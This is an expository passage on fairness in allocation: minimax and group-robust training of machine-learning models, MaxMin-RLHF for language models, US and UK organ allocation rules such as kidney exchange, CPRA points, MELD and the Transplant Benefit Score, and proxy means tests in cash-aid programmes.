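### Why researchers moved away from equal errors

Much of the earlier work on fair machine learning tried to equalise error rates across demographic groups. Diana, Gill and colleagues object in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2021) that this can make predictions worse for the groups that are easiest to predict, without improving them for anyone else.

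Suppose a model forecasts which jobseekers will still be out of work in six months. It misclassifies 10% of city jobseekers and 25% of rural ones, whose records contain less information, and no available model does better for the rural group. The only way to equalise the error rates is to misclassify 25% of city jobseekers too, which doesn't help rural jobseekers. Minimax group fairness doesn't require equal error rates, and would allow a higher city rate only if this lowered the rural one.

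The same holds for any number of groups. If an equal-error model misclassifies 25% of every group, the minimax model misclassifies at most 25% of each, because it makes the highest group error rate as low as possible.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise equal-error methods for levelling down. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers first reclassify the least certain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk", which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains once further false alarms become unacceptable, many standard methods close it by moving some white patients from high risk to low. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without helping any Black patient.

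This happens because requiring equality doesn't specify the level at which the groups should be equal. Developers usually pick the most accurate model among those that make the groups equal enough. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy only slightly, so the most accurate way to close a gap is to change some of them in both groups, in opposite directions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. They acknowledge that the results don't show whether the better-served group's losses were necessary for the other group's gains. They propose instead setting a minimum rate for every group, such as the share of cancers that the system must detect.

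The objection is weaker when a model's prediction determines who gets a scarce resource. If a hospital can scan only 1,000 people, scanning fewer white patients leaves more scans for Black patients.

A defender of equality could also argue that requiring equal errors encourages developers to collect better data. Under such a law, a developer can keep good predictions for the city only by improving the data on the countryside. Under minimax group fairness, a developer who has done the best possible with poor rural data has already met the standard. This is a good reason to demand equal errors before a system goes into use, but a weak justification for making a working cancer test miss more cases, since the patients whose cancers it would miss have no control over what data the developer collects.

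### How the training works

Diana and colleagues' algorithm alternates between training a model and changing how much each group counts:

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the population.
2. Train the model that has the lowest weighted sum of group errors.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × its error), where η is a small step size. The group with the highest error gains the most weight.
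4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, keeping every model.
5. For each prediction, pick one of these models at random.

Choosing a model at random in the last step can make the highest group error lower than any single model could. Suppose there are only two possible models. The first is wrong about 10% of group X and 40% of group Y, and the second about 30% of X and 20% of Y. Used alone, the second is better for the worse-served group, because its highest group error is 30% rather than 40%. Training selects the first model whenever X has more weight, after which Y's weight grows faster until training selects the second. The weights stay in balance only if the second model is selected three times as often as the first. Picking at random from all the rounds then gives both groups an expected error of 25%. Like the kidney lotteries described earlier, this equalises chances, since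 each person's prediction still comes from a single model.

With K groups, the highest expected error of any group is within ε of its lowest possible value after ln K / (2ε²) rounds of training. For two groups and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds. *M²FGB* (2025) tries to reduce the computation needed to fit so many models by building the minimax aim into gradient boosting, an efficient method that combines many small decision trees.

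The proof assumes that step 2 always finds the best model. This is true of linear regression, but no efficient method can guarantee it when minimising the error rate of yes-or-no predictions, so in that case the algorithm is only a heuristic. The guarantee also applies only to the training data. How well it carries over to new people depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

Diana and colleagues tested the approach on six data sets, ranging from the grades of 395 Portuguese pupils to 50,790 internet connections. On COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Florida, the minimax model's error in predicting reoffending was about 32.5% for the worst-served group and as low as 29.5% for others. An algorithm that equalised errors had an error of 38% to 39% for every group, higher than the minimax model's error for its worst-served group. For bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups,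 the only effect of equalising errors was to raise them for autumn and winter.

Minimax training can also make predictions much less accurate for better-served groups. In a model of crime rates in American communities, the mean squared error for communities where white residents were the largest group rose from 0.005 to just below the highest error for any group after training, which was nearly 0.02. These comparisons used the training data, but models trained on two larger data sets did almost as well on new cases.

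A second version of the algorithm lets the designer set a ceiling on every group's error and then minimises the average error. In COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error wrongly predicted reoffending for about 37% of the people in one group who did not reoffend. A model can reduce this rate to zero for every group by predicting that nobody will reoffend, but its overall error is then 44%. With a ceiling of 5% on the rate for every group, the overall error is 39%.

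### The second-worst group and the worst-served person

Minimax training ignores every group except the worst-served. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a counterpart to leximin. It first minimises the highest group error, then chooses among the models that achieve this by minimising the second-highest error, then the third-highest, and so on.

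The exact rule is very sensitive to small mistakes. Suppose one model has errors of 50%, 50% and 0% for three groups, and another has 52%, 0% and 50%. The exact rule selects the first model. But if the developer slightly overestimates the lowest achievable maximum error and allows 51%, an even mixture of the two models meets the limit, with errors of 51%, 25% and 25%. The one-point overestimate therefore lets the second group's error halve and the third group's rise from 0% to 25%. Diana and colleagues give a looser definition that allows for such mistakes, and an algorithm that provably satisfies it when the underlying training problem is convex, as in linear regression. They also prove that the result carries over to new data if there are enough cases from every group.

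Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, does without groups and looks at each person's loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction for that person is. Training minimises

objective = (1/λ) × log(average of e^(λ × loss))

When λ is close to zero, this is the average loss. As λ grows, it approaches the largest individual loss, and Rigobon proves that under standard conditions the best models converge in the same way. Suppose one model gives three people losses of 1, 1 and 4, while another gives them 3 each. The first model has a lower average loss (2 rather than 3) but a higher maximum (4 rather than 3). It does better on the objective until λ reaches about 1.005, after which the second model does better.

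The formula also describes Harsanyi's chooser behind the veil, with λ as the degree of risk aversion. Unlike with the Atkinson formula, adding the same amount to every loss never changes the ranking of models, but multiplying all losses by the same number can. A designer therefore cannot carry a value of λ over from one measure of loss to another.

Rigobon tried the objective on five data sets. With logistic regression, a simple type of model, raising λ clearly reduced the largest individual loss only for COMPAS and the crime data. In COMPAS, protecting the worst-served person in this way also raised the average loss of the worst-served racial group. Neural networks could reduce the largest individual loss in COMPAS without raising the average loss.

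A high λ makes the model very sensitive to outliers. In linear regression, the people with the largest losses determine the fit. Data scientists often discard such cases as noise, but Rigobon observes that a Rawlsian designer would judge the model by them. If a clerk enters a patient's age as 430 instead of 43, that record could change everyone's predictions.

### Results on patient records

An early test of worst-group training on hospital data found little benefit. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict deaths, long stays and readmissions for 212,140 patients at Stanford, and deaths in two smaller intensive-care databases. They grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. They compared ordinary training with alternatives that included separate models for each group, equal sampling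 from all groups, and several versions of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which shifts weight towards the worst-served group much as Diana and colleagues' algorithm does. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives beat ordinary training for any group. When the groups were age bands, group DRO made some predictions worse, especially for younger patients.

Part of the problem was deciding which group was worst served. About 0.6% of Stanford patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. If a model gave each patient the death rate of their age band, its average log loss would be 0.04 for the younger band and 0.17 for the older one. Worst-group training would therefore concentrate on the older patients even if it could not improve the predictions for them any further. Pfohl and colleagues also tried adjusting for this, with little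 success.

The results were hard to interpret because some groups were small. The Stanford data included 8,189 Black patients, about 2% of whom died, so the quarter of the data reserved for testing contained only about 40 deaths in that group. A method could noticeably help or harm these patients without the test detecting it. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a badly served group may require more data about it, or more informative data.

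Later results are more favourable in some settings. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports tests in which ordinary training was wrong about almost everyone in the worst-served group, and group DRO partly corrected this. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026), group DRO raised accuracy for the worst-served group slightly, from 65.0% to 66.5% in an American health survey and from 64.4% to 65.9% across four heart hospitals.

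Konti and colleagues also propose a way to distinguish groups that a model serves badly from groups that are simply hard to predict. They estimate the lowest loss attainable for each group and train on the excess above it. Suppose one group has a loss of 0.60 and could reach 0.55, while another has a loss of 0.50 and could reach 0.30. Ordinary worst-group training concentrates on the first group, whereas excess-loss training concentrates on the second, whose loss can fall further. This moves training from something like the greatest-need rule towards the greatest-gain rule. A group with very poor predictions gets no extra weight if nothing can improve them.

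On 128,680 breast-imaging records, their full method, which also shares information between groups, had a highest group loss of 1.05, compared with 2.44 to 3.69 for three recent alternatives. But its accuracy for the worst-served group was 62.2%, slightly below the best alternative's 64.5%. It also did worse than the alternatives on a version of the heart data in which the hospitals had no measurements in common. Konti and colleagues suspect that unreliable estimates of what was attainable were the cause. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the allowance for uncertainty cut the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, which made the room for improvement there look far larger than it probably was.

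Protecting a very small group can also worsen a model's performance for everyone else. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) started with a model that detected only 37% of cases. Penalising the average unfairness across groups reduced it by 85% and slightly improved detection, but left a large disparity for Asian patients, who made up 2% of the sample. Some models chosen to protect the worst-treated group nearly removed that disparity, but their overall detection rate was 6 to 11 percentage points lower.

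How developers define the groups may matter more than which training method they use. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models on four data sets in which they had planted a misleading shortcut. In one, the models had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Pacemakers were correlated with the disease in the training images but not in the test images, and the correlation was stronger for one sex than for the other. The models therefore relied on pacemakers, and their accuracy differed between men and women.

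The obvious response is to treat men and women as the groups to protect. But the pacemaker was a reliable guide in 95% of the images for one sex and 80% for the other, so it remains a useful shortcut however the training weights the two. Grouping images by pacemaker and disease together gives more weight to the cases where the shortcut fails. This table shows accuracy for the worse-served of the two groups, such as men and women, averaged over the four data sets:

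| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-served group |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% |
| The two groups themselves | 69.4% |
| Shortcut and correct answer | 77.9% |

Grouping patients by something other than sex was therefore the best way to help the worse-served sex. Alloula and colleagues advise against using these methods if nobody knows what causes the disparity. However, their experiments concern shortcuts, and a group may also do badly because there is too little data about it.

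Broad groups can hide the people a model serves worst. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing tool for clinical models, cites chest X-ray research in which missed diagnoses were most common among patients in more than one minority group, even when overall performance was high. A group can also change after training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one method narrowly led on a standard test of worst-group accuracy, but its score fell by about 35% when the make-up of the minority group changed.

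### Accurate forecasts and unserved patients

Even perfect worst-group training would not make an allocator follow maximin, because the training reduces prediction error, whereas maximin concerns welfare. A model that made no errors about the three kidney patients would satisfy minimax group fairness, but a utilitarian allocator using its forecasts would still leave A without a kidney.

Better forecasts can even hurt the worst-off. Under the greatest-gain rule, A might get a kidney if the model overestimates A's gain from a transplant, but a more accurate model would exclude people like A more reliably. The group with the highest prediction error may also be well off, for example if wealthy patients have unusual tests that are hard to interpret. And a model can accurately predict the wrong thing, such as health spending instead of illness.

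The experiments in this field therefore bear on whether an allocator that already has a defensible rule will apply it equally well to everyone. They provide little evidence about whether scarce goods should go to the worst-off. Leximin depends on this equal application as much as any other rule, since the allocator has to identify the worst-off person.

### Language models and conflicting preferences

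Developers of language models face a similar problem when people disagree about what makes a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the figures were 72% and 42%.

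Their alternative sorts people into groups by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. It then repeatedly adjusts the language model in favour of the group whose expected reward is lowest. In one test, the larger group preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 57.5% of the time, and the smaller group 60%. With a single reward model trained on the ten-to-one mixture, the figures were 55% and 45%. GPT-4 again stood in for the people, and the test used only 50 prompts, so the 2.5-point improvement for the larger group means little.

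Choices between answers also show only differences in reward, but maximin requires comparing levels of reward between groups. If developers added 5 to every reward for one group, the rewards would still predict the same choices, but a different group could count as worst off. Developers therefore have to set a common zero point in some other way, and where they set it can determine which group the training protects.

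*MPO* (2025) treats the maximin objective as a generalisation of training on a weighted sum of rewards, and combines separately trained models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty, so the "worst-off" group is the hardest problems. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses giving each user a personal reward function. This avoids much of the conflict between users because one user's answer does not use up another's, whereas a kidney given to one patient is unavailable to others.

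Human feedback, however, is scarce. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) let AI simulators make most of the comparisons and decide whose real opinions to collect, with priority for a designated group and for people whom the existing data represented poorly. Training on simulated answers alone predicted people's preferences less accurately than training on everyone's true answers, and collecting human answers for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the average gap. Pfohl and colleagues recommended the same kind of remedy for hospitals, which was to collect more data on the people a model serves badly instead of giving extra weight to the data it already has.

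## Organ allocation

About 94,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney at any time, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). In 2025, 15,274 people donated kidneys after death and 6,521 while alive. Even if every deceased donor had supplied two usable kidneys, there would have been enough for only about 40% of those waiting. Software matches or ranks the patients, but its objective depends on the organ, the country and whether the donor is alive.

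### How kidney exchange works

Kidney exchange, as in the earlier lottery example, lets patients whose willing donors have the wrong blood or tissue type trade donors. *Update Kidney Paired Donation Policy*, from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), uses the official American term, kidney paired donation. The OPTN makes the national rules for allocating organs.

In a cycle, each donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and the last donor gives to the patient in the first. A chain starts with someone who has no paired patient and gives a kidney to a stranger. The stranger's own donor then gives to another patient, and so on. Surgeons carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time. Otherwise, a donor could back out after their partner received a kidney and leave another pair with nothing to trade. Most programmes therefore limit cycles to two or three pairs.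 A donor who backs out of a chain ends it but leaves nobody worse off, so chains can run over a longer period and include many more people.

The matching software selects the set of cycles and chains with the greatest total weight in which no donor gives twice. If every transplant has a weight of 1, this maximises the number of transplants. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, report that exchanges typically use this utilitarian objective or something close to it. They worked on the national exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), where a committee of doctors and policymakers sets the weights.

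### Patients left out of the largest plan

Pregnancy, blood transfusions and earlier transplants can leave a patient with antibodies that attack most donors' tissue. The calculated panel reactive antibody (CPRA) estimates the percentage of donors whose tissue type the patient would reject. A patient with a CPRA of 95 could accept about one donor in 20, before considering blood type. The UNOS exchange counts patients with a CPRA of at least 80 as highly sensitised. When Dickerson and colleagues wrote, this group made up about 17% of adults waiting for a deceased donor's kidney but about 60% of the exchange. One likely reason is that easy-to-match pairs soon find a swap and leave.

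Maximising the number of transplants counts a sensitised patient's transplant the same as anyone else's. But these patients fit into few cycles, and the donors they need are often useful in other cycles. In the earlier example with four pairs, the first could swap only with the second, which was also needed for a three-way swap. If the first pair's patient is sensitised, guaranteeing that patient a kidney reduces transplants from three to two, so the price of fairness is one third.

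McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, extend this case to any limit on cycle length. If L pairs can form a cycle and the sensitised patient's pair can swap with only one of them, including that patient replaces L transplants with two. The price of fairness is then (L−2)/L. It can be higher with chains. Suppose an unpaired donor could either start a chain of R transplants or give to a sensitised patient whose own donor suits nobody. Choosing the sensitised patient means one transplant instead of R, so the price of fairness is (R−1)/R.

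| Longest cycle or chain allowed | Loss in the cycle example | Loss in the chain example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 95% |

In a worse case, even with cycles limited to three pairs, a sensitised patient's only possible swap might use two easy-to-match pairs that could each have completed a different three-way swap. Including the sensitised patient would then reduce the number of transplants from six to three.

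### Why large pools lose less

The price of fairness is much lower in the standard random model of a large exchange, which assigns blood types and tissue-type clashes to pairs at random. Dickerson and colleagues study a rule that first matches as many sensitised patients as possible and then maximises the total number of matches. They prove that, as the pool grows, the price of fairness is almost certain to be at most 2/33, or about 6%. With American blood-type frequencies, the limit is about 1.5%.

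Prioritising sensitised patients lowers the total number of transplants only slightly, because the allocator can usually include a sensitised patient by leaving out someone else of the same blood type, without reducing the total. The exception is type O patients with type AB donors, because type O patients can accept only type O kidneys and AB donors can give only to AB patients.

Suppose an AB patient has a type O donor with the wrong tissue type. That donor's kidney could go to an O patient, whose type A donor gives to an A patient, whose AB donor gives to the original AB patient. This makes three transplants. If the O kidney instead goes to a sensitised O patient with an AB donor, that donor's kidney goes to the original AB patient, and the swap ends after two transplants. Each time the sensitised patient is chosen in this way, there is one fewer transplant, but few pairs have this combination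 of blood types.

Dickerson and colleagues' proof did not include chains of transplants, which start with an unpaired donor. McElfresh and Dickerson show that adding unpaired donors never raises the 2/33 limit on the share of transplants lost by prioritising hard-to-match patients. The loss falls to zero once there is more than one unpaired donor for every eight patient-donor pairs.

Real exchanges are smaller, and their patients have fewer possible matches. Dickerson and colleagues tested absolute priority on the first 73 rounds of matching in the UNOS exchange, from October 2010 to August 2013. It reduced matches by 4.1% on average, or about half a match per round. Roughly half the rounds had no loss by the exchange's own weighted measure, but the worst round lost a third of its matches.

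These figures hold only if every planned transplant takes place, but most do not, because a later test reveals a problem or somebody falls ill. If each donation has a 30% chance of going ahead and a swap requires all of its donations, a two-way swap produces an average of 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 transplants and a three-way swap 3 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.08. Using the longer swap to reach a sensitised patient would therefore lose more than half the expected transplants. When Dickerson and colleagues let the chance of success vary widely between matches, absolute priority eliminated nearly all the expected benefit in some rounds.

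However, counting the loss one round at a time probably exaggerates it. An easy-to-match pair that misses a swap this week may find another next week, while a sensitised patient may wait months for the next suitable donor. McElfresh and Dickerson leave open the question of how priority affects matching in the long term.

### A limit on the cost of priority

An exchange can also give sensitised patients extra weight instead of absolute priority, counting each of their transplants as 1 + γ. Even a small γ can cause a large loss of transplants. At γ = 1, a chain of ten sensitised patients scores 20 and is chosen over a chain of 19 other patients, which scores 19, so nine fewer patients receive transplants. McElfresh and Dickerson prove that, without a limit on chain length, the share of transplants lost (the "price of fairness") can approach γ/(1+γ), which is one half in this case.

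They propose a hybrid rule that switches to maximising the total when priority would cost too much. It builds on the rule by Hooker and Williams described earlier, which protects the worst-off only up to a margin Δ. For two groups with total benefits u₁ and u₂, that rule is:

score = 2 × (the smaller of u₁ and u₂) + Δ, if the gap between them is at most Δ

score = u₁ + u₂, if the gap is larger

This protects whichever group gets less. An exchange that wants to favour sensitised patients in particular needs a different formula. If S is the number of transplants for sensitised patients and E is the number for everyone else, McElfresh and Dickerson's version is:

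| Difference between the groups | Score |
|---|---|
| E exceeds S by more than Δ | S + E − Δ |
| The gap is at most Δ | 2S |
| S exceeds E by more than Δ | S + E + Δ |

When the best plans tie in the middle row, the allocator chooses the one with more transplants for other patients. Adding or subtracting Δ in the other rows keeps the score from jumping at the boundaries.

Suppose one plan provides transplants for two sensitised patients and eight others, and a second provides them for three sensitised patients and five others. At Δ = 3, the first plan scores 10 − 3 = 7 and the second scores 6, so the allocator chooses the first. At Δ = 5, the scores are 5 and 6, so the allocator chooses the second, which provides two fewer transplants overall but helps one more sensitised patient. The two plans tie at Δ = 4.

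McElfresh and Dickerson prove that the price of fairness under this rule is at most 2Δ divided by the largest possible total, but the actual loss can be far smaller. To guarantee a loss of no more than 20% in the example, a policymaker would have to set Δ at 1. The allocator would then reject the second plan, even though its loss is exactly 20%.

The rule can also fail to select a plan that helps more sensitised patients without reducing the total number of patients served. Suppose a third plan serves three sensitised patients and seven others. It has the same total as the first plan and helps one more sensitised patient, but at Δ = 1 both plans score 9, so the published algorithm may choose either. An exchange could fix this by breaking such ties in favour of sensitised patients, much as Freedman and colleagues' algorithm used public judgements only to choose between plans of equal size.

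McElfresh and Dickerson tested the rule on 314 UNOS exchanges from 2010 to 2016, varying the limits on chains and the chance that a planned transplant would go ahead. With Δ at a tenth of the largest total, the loss never exceeded the guaranteed 20%. But when transplants were unlikely to go ahead, sensitised patients got nothing in the worst case. An alternative rule, which guaranteed these patients at least a tenth of the most they could get, always met its target, but its worst-case loss rose steadily as transplants became less likely to go ahead.

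A policymaker can therefore guarantee a minimum for sensitised patients or limit the total loss across all patients, but may not be able to do both. Hospitals could reduce this conflict by testing compatibility more thoroughly before matching, since the largest losses came from plans that were unlikely to work.

### Kidneys from deceased donors

Dialysis keeps many people with kidney failure alive while they wait, so deceased donors' kidneys do not usually go to whoever would die first. American rules sort patients into classes and rank them by points within each class. A patient earns one point for each year of waiting, usually counted from the start of dialysis.

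Sensitised patients get extra points on a steep scale. A CPRA of 80 to 84 adds about 2.5 points, while 98 adds about 24, 99 adds about 50 and 100 adds about 202. The highest award equals two centuries of waiting, which in effect gives these patients absolute priority over others in the same class. The points compensate patients for how rarely a suitable kidney becomes available, but not for being sicker. The scale therefore resembles maximin over people's chances of a transplant more than over their health.

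The rules also match the kidneys likely to last longest with the patients likely to live longest. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) ranks kidneys by how soon they are likely to fail, and a lower number is better. The Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) score ranks patients using their age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. Patients in the best fifth by EPTS get priority for kidneys in the best fifth by KDPI, although some groups, such as extremely sensitised patients, come before them.

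Suppose one kidney would last 18 years and another 8, while one patient would live for 25 years with a working kidney and another for 9. Giving the better kidney to the patient who would live longer provides 18 + 8 = 26 years with a working transplant. Swapping the kidneys provides only 8 + 9 = 17 years, because the better one would still be working when its recipient died. Compared with the swap, the first patient gains ten years and the second loses one. Matching kidneys to patients in this way serves a utilitarian aim, while the points for waiting reward something that is not a measure of welfare.

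### The paused kidney score

The OPTN's kidney committee has been working on replacing the classes with a single score for each patient, an approach called continuous distribution. Because the boundaries between classes are hard, a small difference in one characteristic can outweigh a large difference in another. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) describes a score that would combine ten characteristics. A rating scale would turn each characteristic into points, and a weight would set how much those points count. For distance, a patient would get full points up to 50 nautical miles from the donor's hospital, 85% at 250 and 25% at 500.

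The committee began choosing weights in 2021 with a public exercise in which people ranked the goals of allocation. It also consulted focus groups of patients and of organ recovery organisations. Researchers then simulated the results of the first proposed weights. Such simulations show what a set of weights would do, but the committee must still guess which set to try next. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) observe that policymakers' analytical tools had advanced little since simulation was introduced in 1995.

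The committee therefore turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a method that works in the other direction. It chose the results it wanted, and researchers searched for weights that would come closest to producing them. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes how this combination of machine learning, simulation and optimisation lets policymakers explore how much of one goal they must give up to gain more of another. The targets for kidneys included the following:

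| Characteristic | Target |
|---|---|
| Antibodies (CPRA) | Equal access at every level, with as much as possible for patients at 99.9 or above |
| Expected survival (EPTS) | Keep the current transplant rate for the best fifth, and equalise access for everyone else |
| Blood type | No loss of access, especially for types O and B |
| Waiting time | Give kidneys to people who have waited as long as possible |
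| Distance | Keep journeys short, especially for kidneys likely to fail sooner |

The ethical choices are mostly in the targets, which determine the weights. A target of equal access reduces the penalty for having antibodies, and a target of keeping the transplant rate for the best fifth protects an existing advantage. Adding the ratings into one score doesn't make the system utilitarian, because the ratings don't measure welfare. The targets largely carried over the compromises in the existing rules because the original aim was to change the method with as little disruption as possible.

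In 2023 the OPTN's board told the committee to pursue efficiency as well, by reducing the number of donated kidneys that go unused. This could conflict with the earlier targets. One idea was to reverse the points for waiting time when a kidney is hard to place, since patients who have waited a long time may prefer to wait for a better one. No version of the simulator could reliably predict how long kidneys would spend on ice before transplant, so the optimisation could not properly account for that delay.

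Public commenters in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) also questioned whether tiny differences in the score should decide who gets a kidney. One participant compared the plan to LYFT, or "life years from transplant", an earlier proposal that relied heavily on how many years a transplant would add and that the transplant community had rejected. The comparison seems overstated, because expected survival is only one of many considerations in the new score.

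Work on the score stopped in July 2025, according to the kidney committee's November minutes (OPTN, 2025). The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, had ordered the pause after reviewing cases in which organs went to patients out of their official order. Organisations that recover organs sometimes skip down the list to place a kidney that might otherwise go to waste. In an August memo, HRSA (2025) said it expected work on continuous distribution to resume as resources became available. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) ties the restart to fixing the out-of-order allocations, and reports that in January officials were reviewing three draft proposals to fix them.

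In its May update, HRSA (2026) announced new weights for lungs but no restart for kidneys. Lungs have been allocated by a single score since March 2023, and that score was designed partly with the optimisation method used for kidneys. The OPTN's board changed the lung weights by emergency action so that organs would travel shorter distances. A single score is easy to adjust this way, but every change in a weight also changes which patients come first.

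### Livers for the sickest or for those who gain most

No treatment replaces a failing liver for long in the way that dialysis replaces a failing kidney, so urgency matters much more. Since 2002, the United States has ranked most adults by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which predicts the risk of dying within three months without a transplant. The original formula uses three blood tests:

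MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin shows how well the liver clears waste, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine reflects kidney function. A patient with values of 2, 1.5 and 1 has a MELD score of about 14, while one with values of 10, 2.5 and 2 scores about 32 and comes first. A newer version of the score, in use since 2023, adds albumin and sex, partly because creatinine understates kidney problems in women. Neither version accounts for how long a patient would live after the transplant.

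In 2018 the United Kingdom adopted a score that does. For each available liver, the Transplant Benefit Score combines information about the donor and the patient to estimate:

benefit = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the same period without a transplant

Someone who would gain 1,200 days therefore comes before someone who would gain 370, even if the second patient would otherwise die much sooner.

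However, the score's five-year limit excludes most of what a young patient can gain. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 2.5 years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live for nine months without and 12 years with. The younger patient would gain 37.5 years and the older one 11.25. If we count only the next five years, the gains are 2.5 and 4.25 years, so the older patient comes first.

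In 2024, Attia and colleagues applied the score to patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh and found this pattern. Patients aged 60 or over had a median predicted benefit nearly twice that of patients aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally ill by MELD. Predicted survival with a transplant was about 1,600 of the next 1,826 days for both groups. Without a transplant, median predicted survival was about 260 days for the older group and 860 for the younger.

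The difference in benefit therefore came almost entirely from predicted survival without a transplant. If nearly everyone would survive most of the five years after surgery, subtracting the time they would survive without it ranks them mainly by need. The score's formula follows the greatest-gain rule, but in these cases it ranks patients much more as the greatest-need rule would. It differs from MELD because it covers a longer period and predicts earlier death for older patients.

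Extending the horizon to ten years would still put the 65-year-old in the example first, by 9.25 years to 7.5. The younger patient would come first only if the horizon passed 13.75 years, and doctors have far less evidence about survival that far ahead. A longer horizon would also make the score more utilitarian by giving more weight to patients with many years to gain.

Whether the five-year score neglects the worst-off depends on the welfare measure, as it did with the three kidney patients. Leximin on remaining years would choose the older patient, as the score does, while leximin on length of life would choose the 30-year-old. The score's designers largely settled this question when they chose a five-year horizon, without having to address it openly.

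### What each system pursues

| System | Main objective in practice | Who gets extra priority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney exchange | Most transplants, with some weighting | Patients with few possible donors, in some programmes |
| American deceased-donor kidneys | A mixture of waiting time, access and years of kidney function | Sensitised patients, children and former donors |
| American livers | Greatest need over three months | Patients most likely to die soon |
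| British livers under the 2018 score | Greatest gain over five years, which is often close to greatest need | Patients with little time left who are likely to survive surgery |

American liver allocation comes closest to leximin on remaining life, because it gives priority to the patients in greatest need. But the MELD score measures only the risk of dying within three months. Two patients with the same risk rank equally, even if one would live for a year without a transplant and the other for ten.

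## Cash aid and homelessness services

Because money can be divided, unlike a kidney, the rules differ much less over how to allocate it. Suppose three households live on $1, $2 and $4 a day and an agency has $3 a day to share out. Maximin raises the two poorest to $3 each. A prioritarian rule with any inequality aversion above zero gives the same result, because each dollar adds one dollar to some household's consumption and counts for more the poorer the household is. The two rules can lead to different recipients only if some households would gain more than others from the same money.

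Cash programmes now cover up to 1.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Cash Transfers* (Niehaus and Suri, 2025). Most target the poorest households, but the governments that run them rarely know what households earn or consume.

### How programmes look for the poorest

The usual substitute is a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from easily observed traits such as its flooring, livestock and number of children. Researchers fit the formula to a survey that measured consumption directly. The programme then applies it to all applicants and pays those whose predicted consumption falls below a cut-off. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) points out that this procedure has no obvious formal link to minimising any loss of welfare.

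These tests miss most of the poor. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites a 2018 study of nine African countries in which a basic test overlooked 72% of poor households on average, while 37% of the households it selected were not poor. In a district with 1,000 households, 200 of them poor, such a test would select 56 poor households and 33 that were not poor, leaving 144 poor households with nothing. Choosing 89 households at random would reach only about 18 poor ones, so the test is still much better than chance. Not all programmes are better than chance, however. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, by Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues, cites a 2004 review in which one in four anti-poverty programmes was regressive.

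The test selects so few households because it predicts averages. Suppose 100 households have the same kind of house and number of children, and live on an average of $2.50 a day, but ten live on less than $1. The formula predicts $2.50 for all 100, so none qualifies if the cut-off is $2. This matters a great deal for maximin because the worst-off household in a district is likely to be much poorer than its house and family size suggest.

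The traits used in proxy means tests also change slowly. A family whose main earner falls ill this month still has the same floor and roof, so Niehaus and Suri think these tests cannot respond to sudden losses of income. They also cite evidence that most underweight women and undernourished children in sub-Saharan Africa do not live in the poorest households, so a programme could find every poor household and still miss many of the worst-off people.

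Gathering the data for the test uses money that could have gone to recipients. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) examines this trade-off for a hypothetical programme in Ethiopia, where a survey costs $13 per household and a transfer is worth $100. If one household in five qualifies, the agency spends $65 on surveys for every household it pays. If only one in 50 qualifies, it spends $650, more than six times the transfer.

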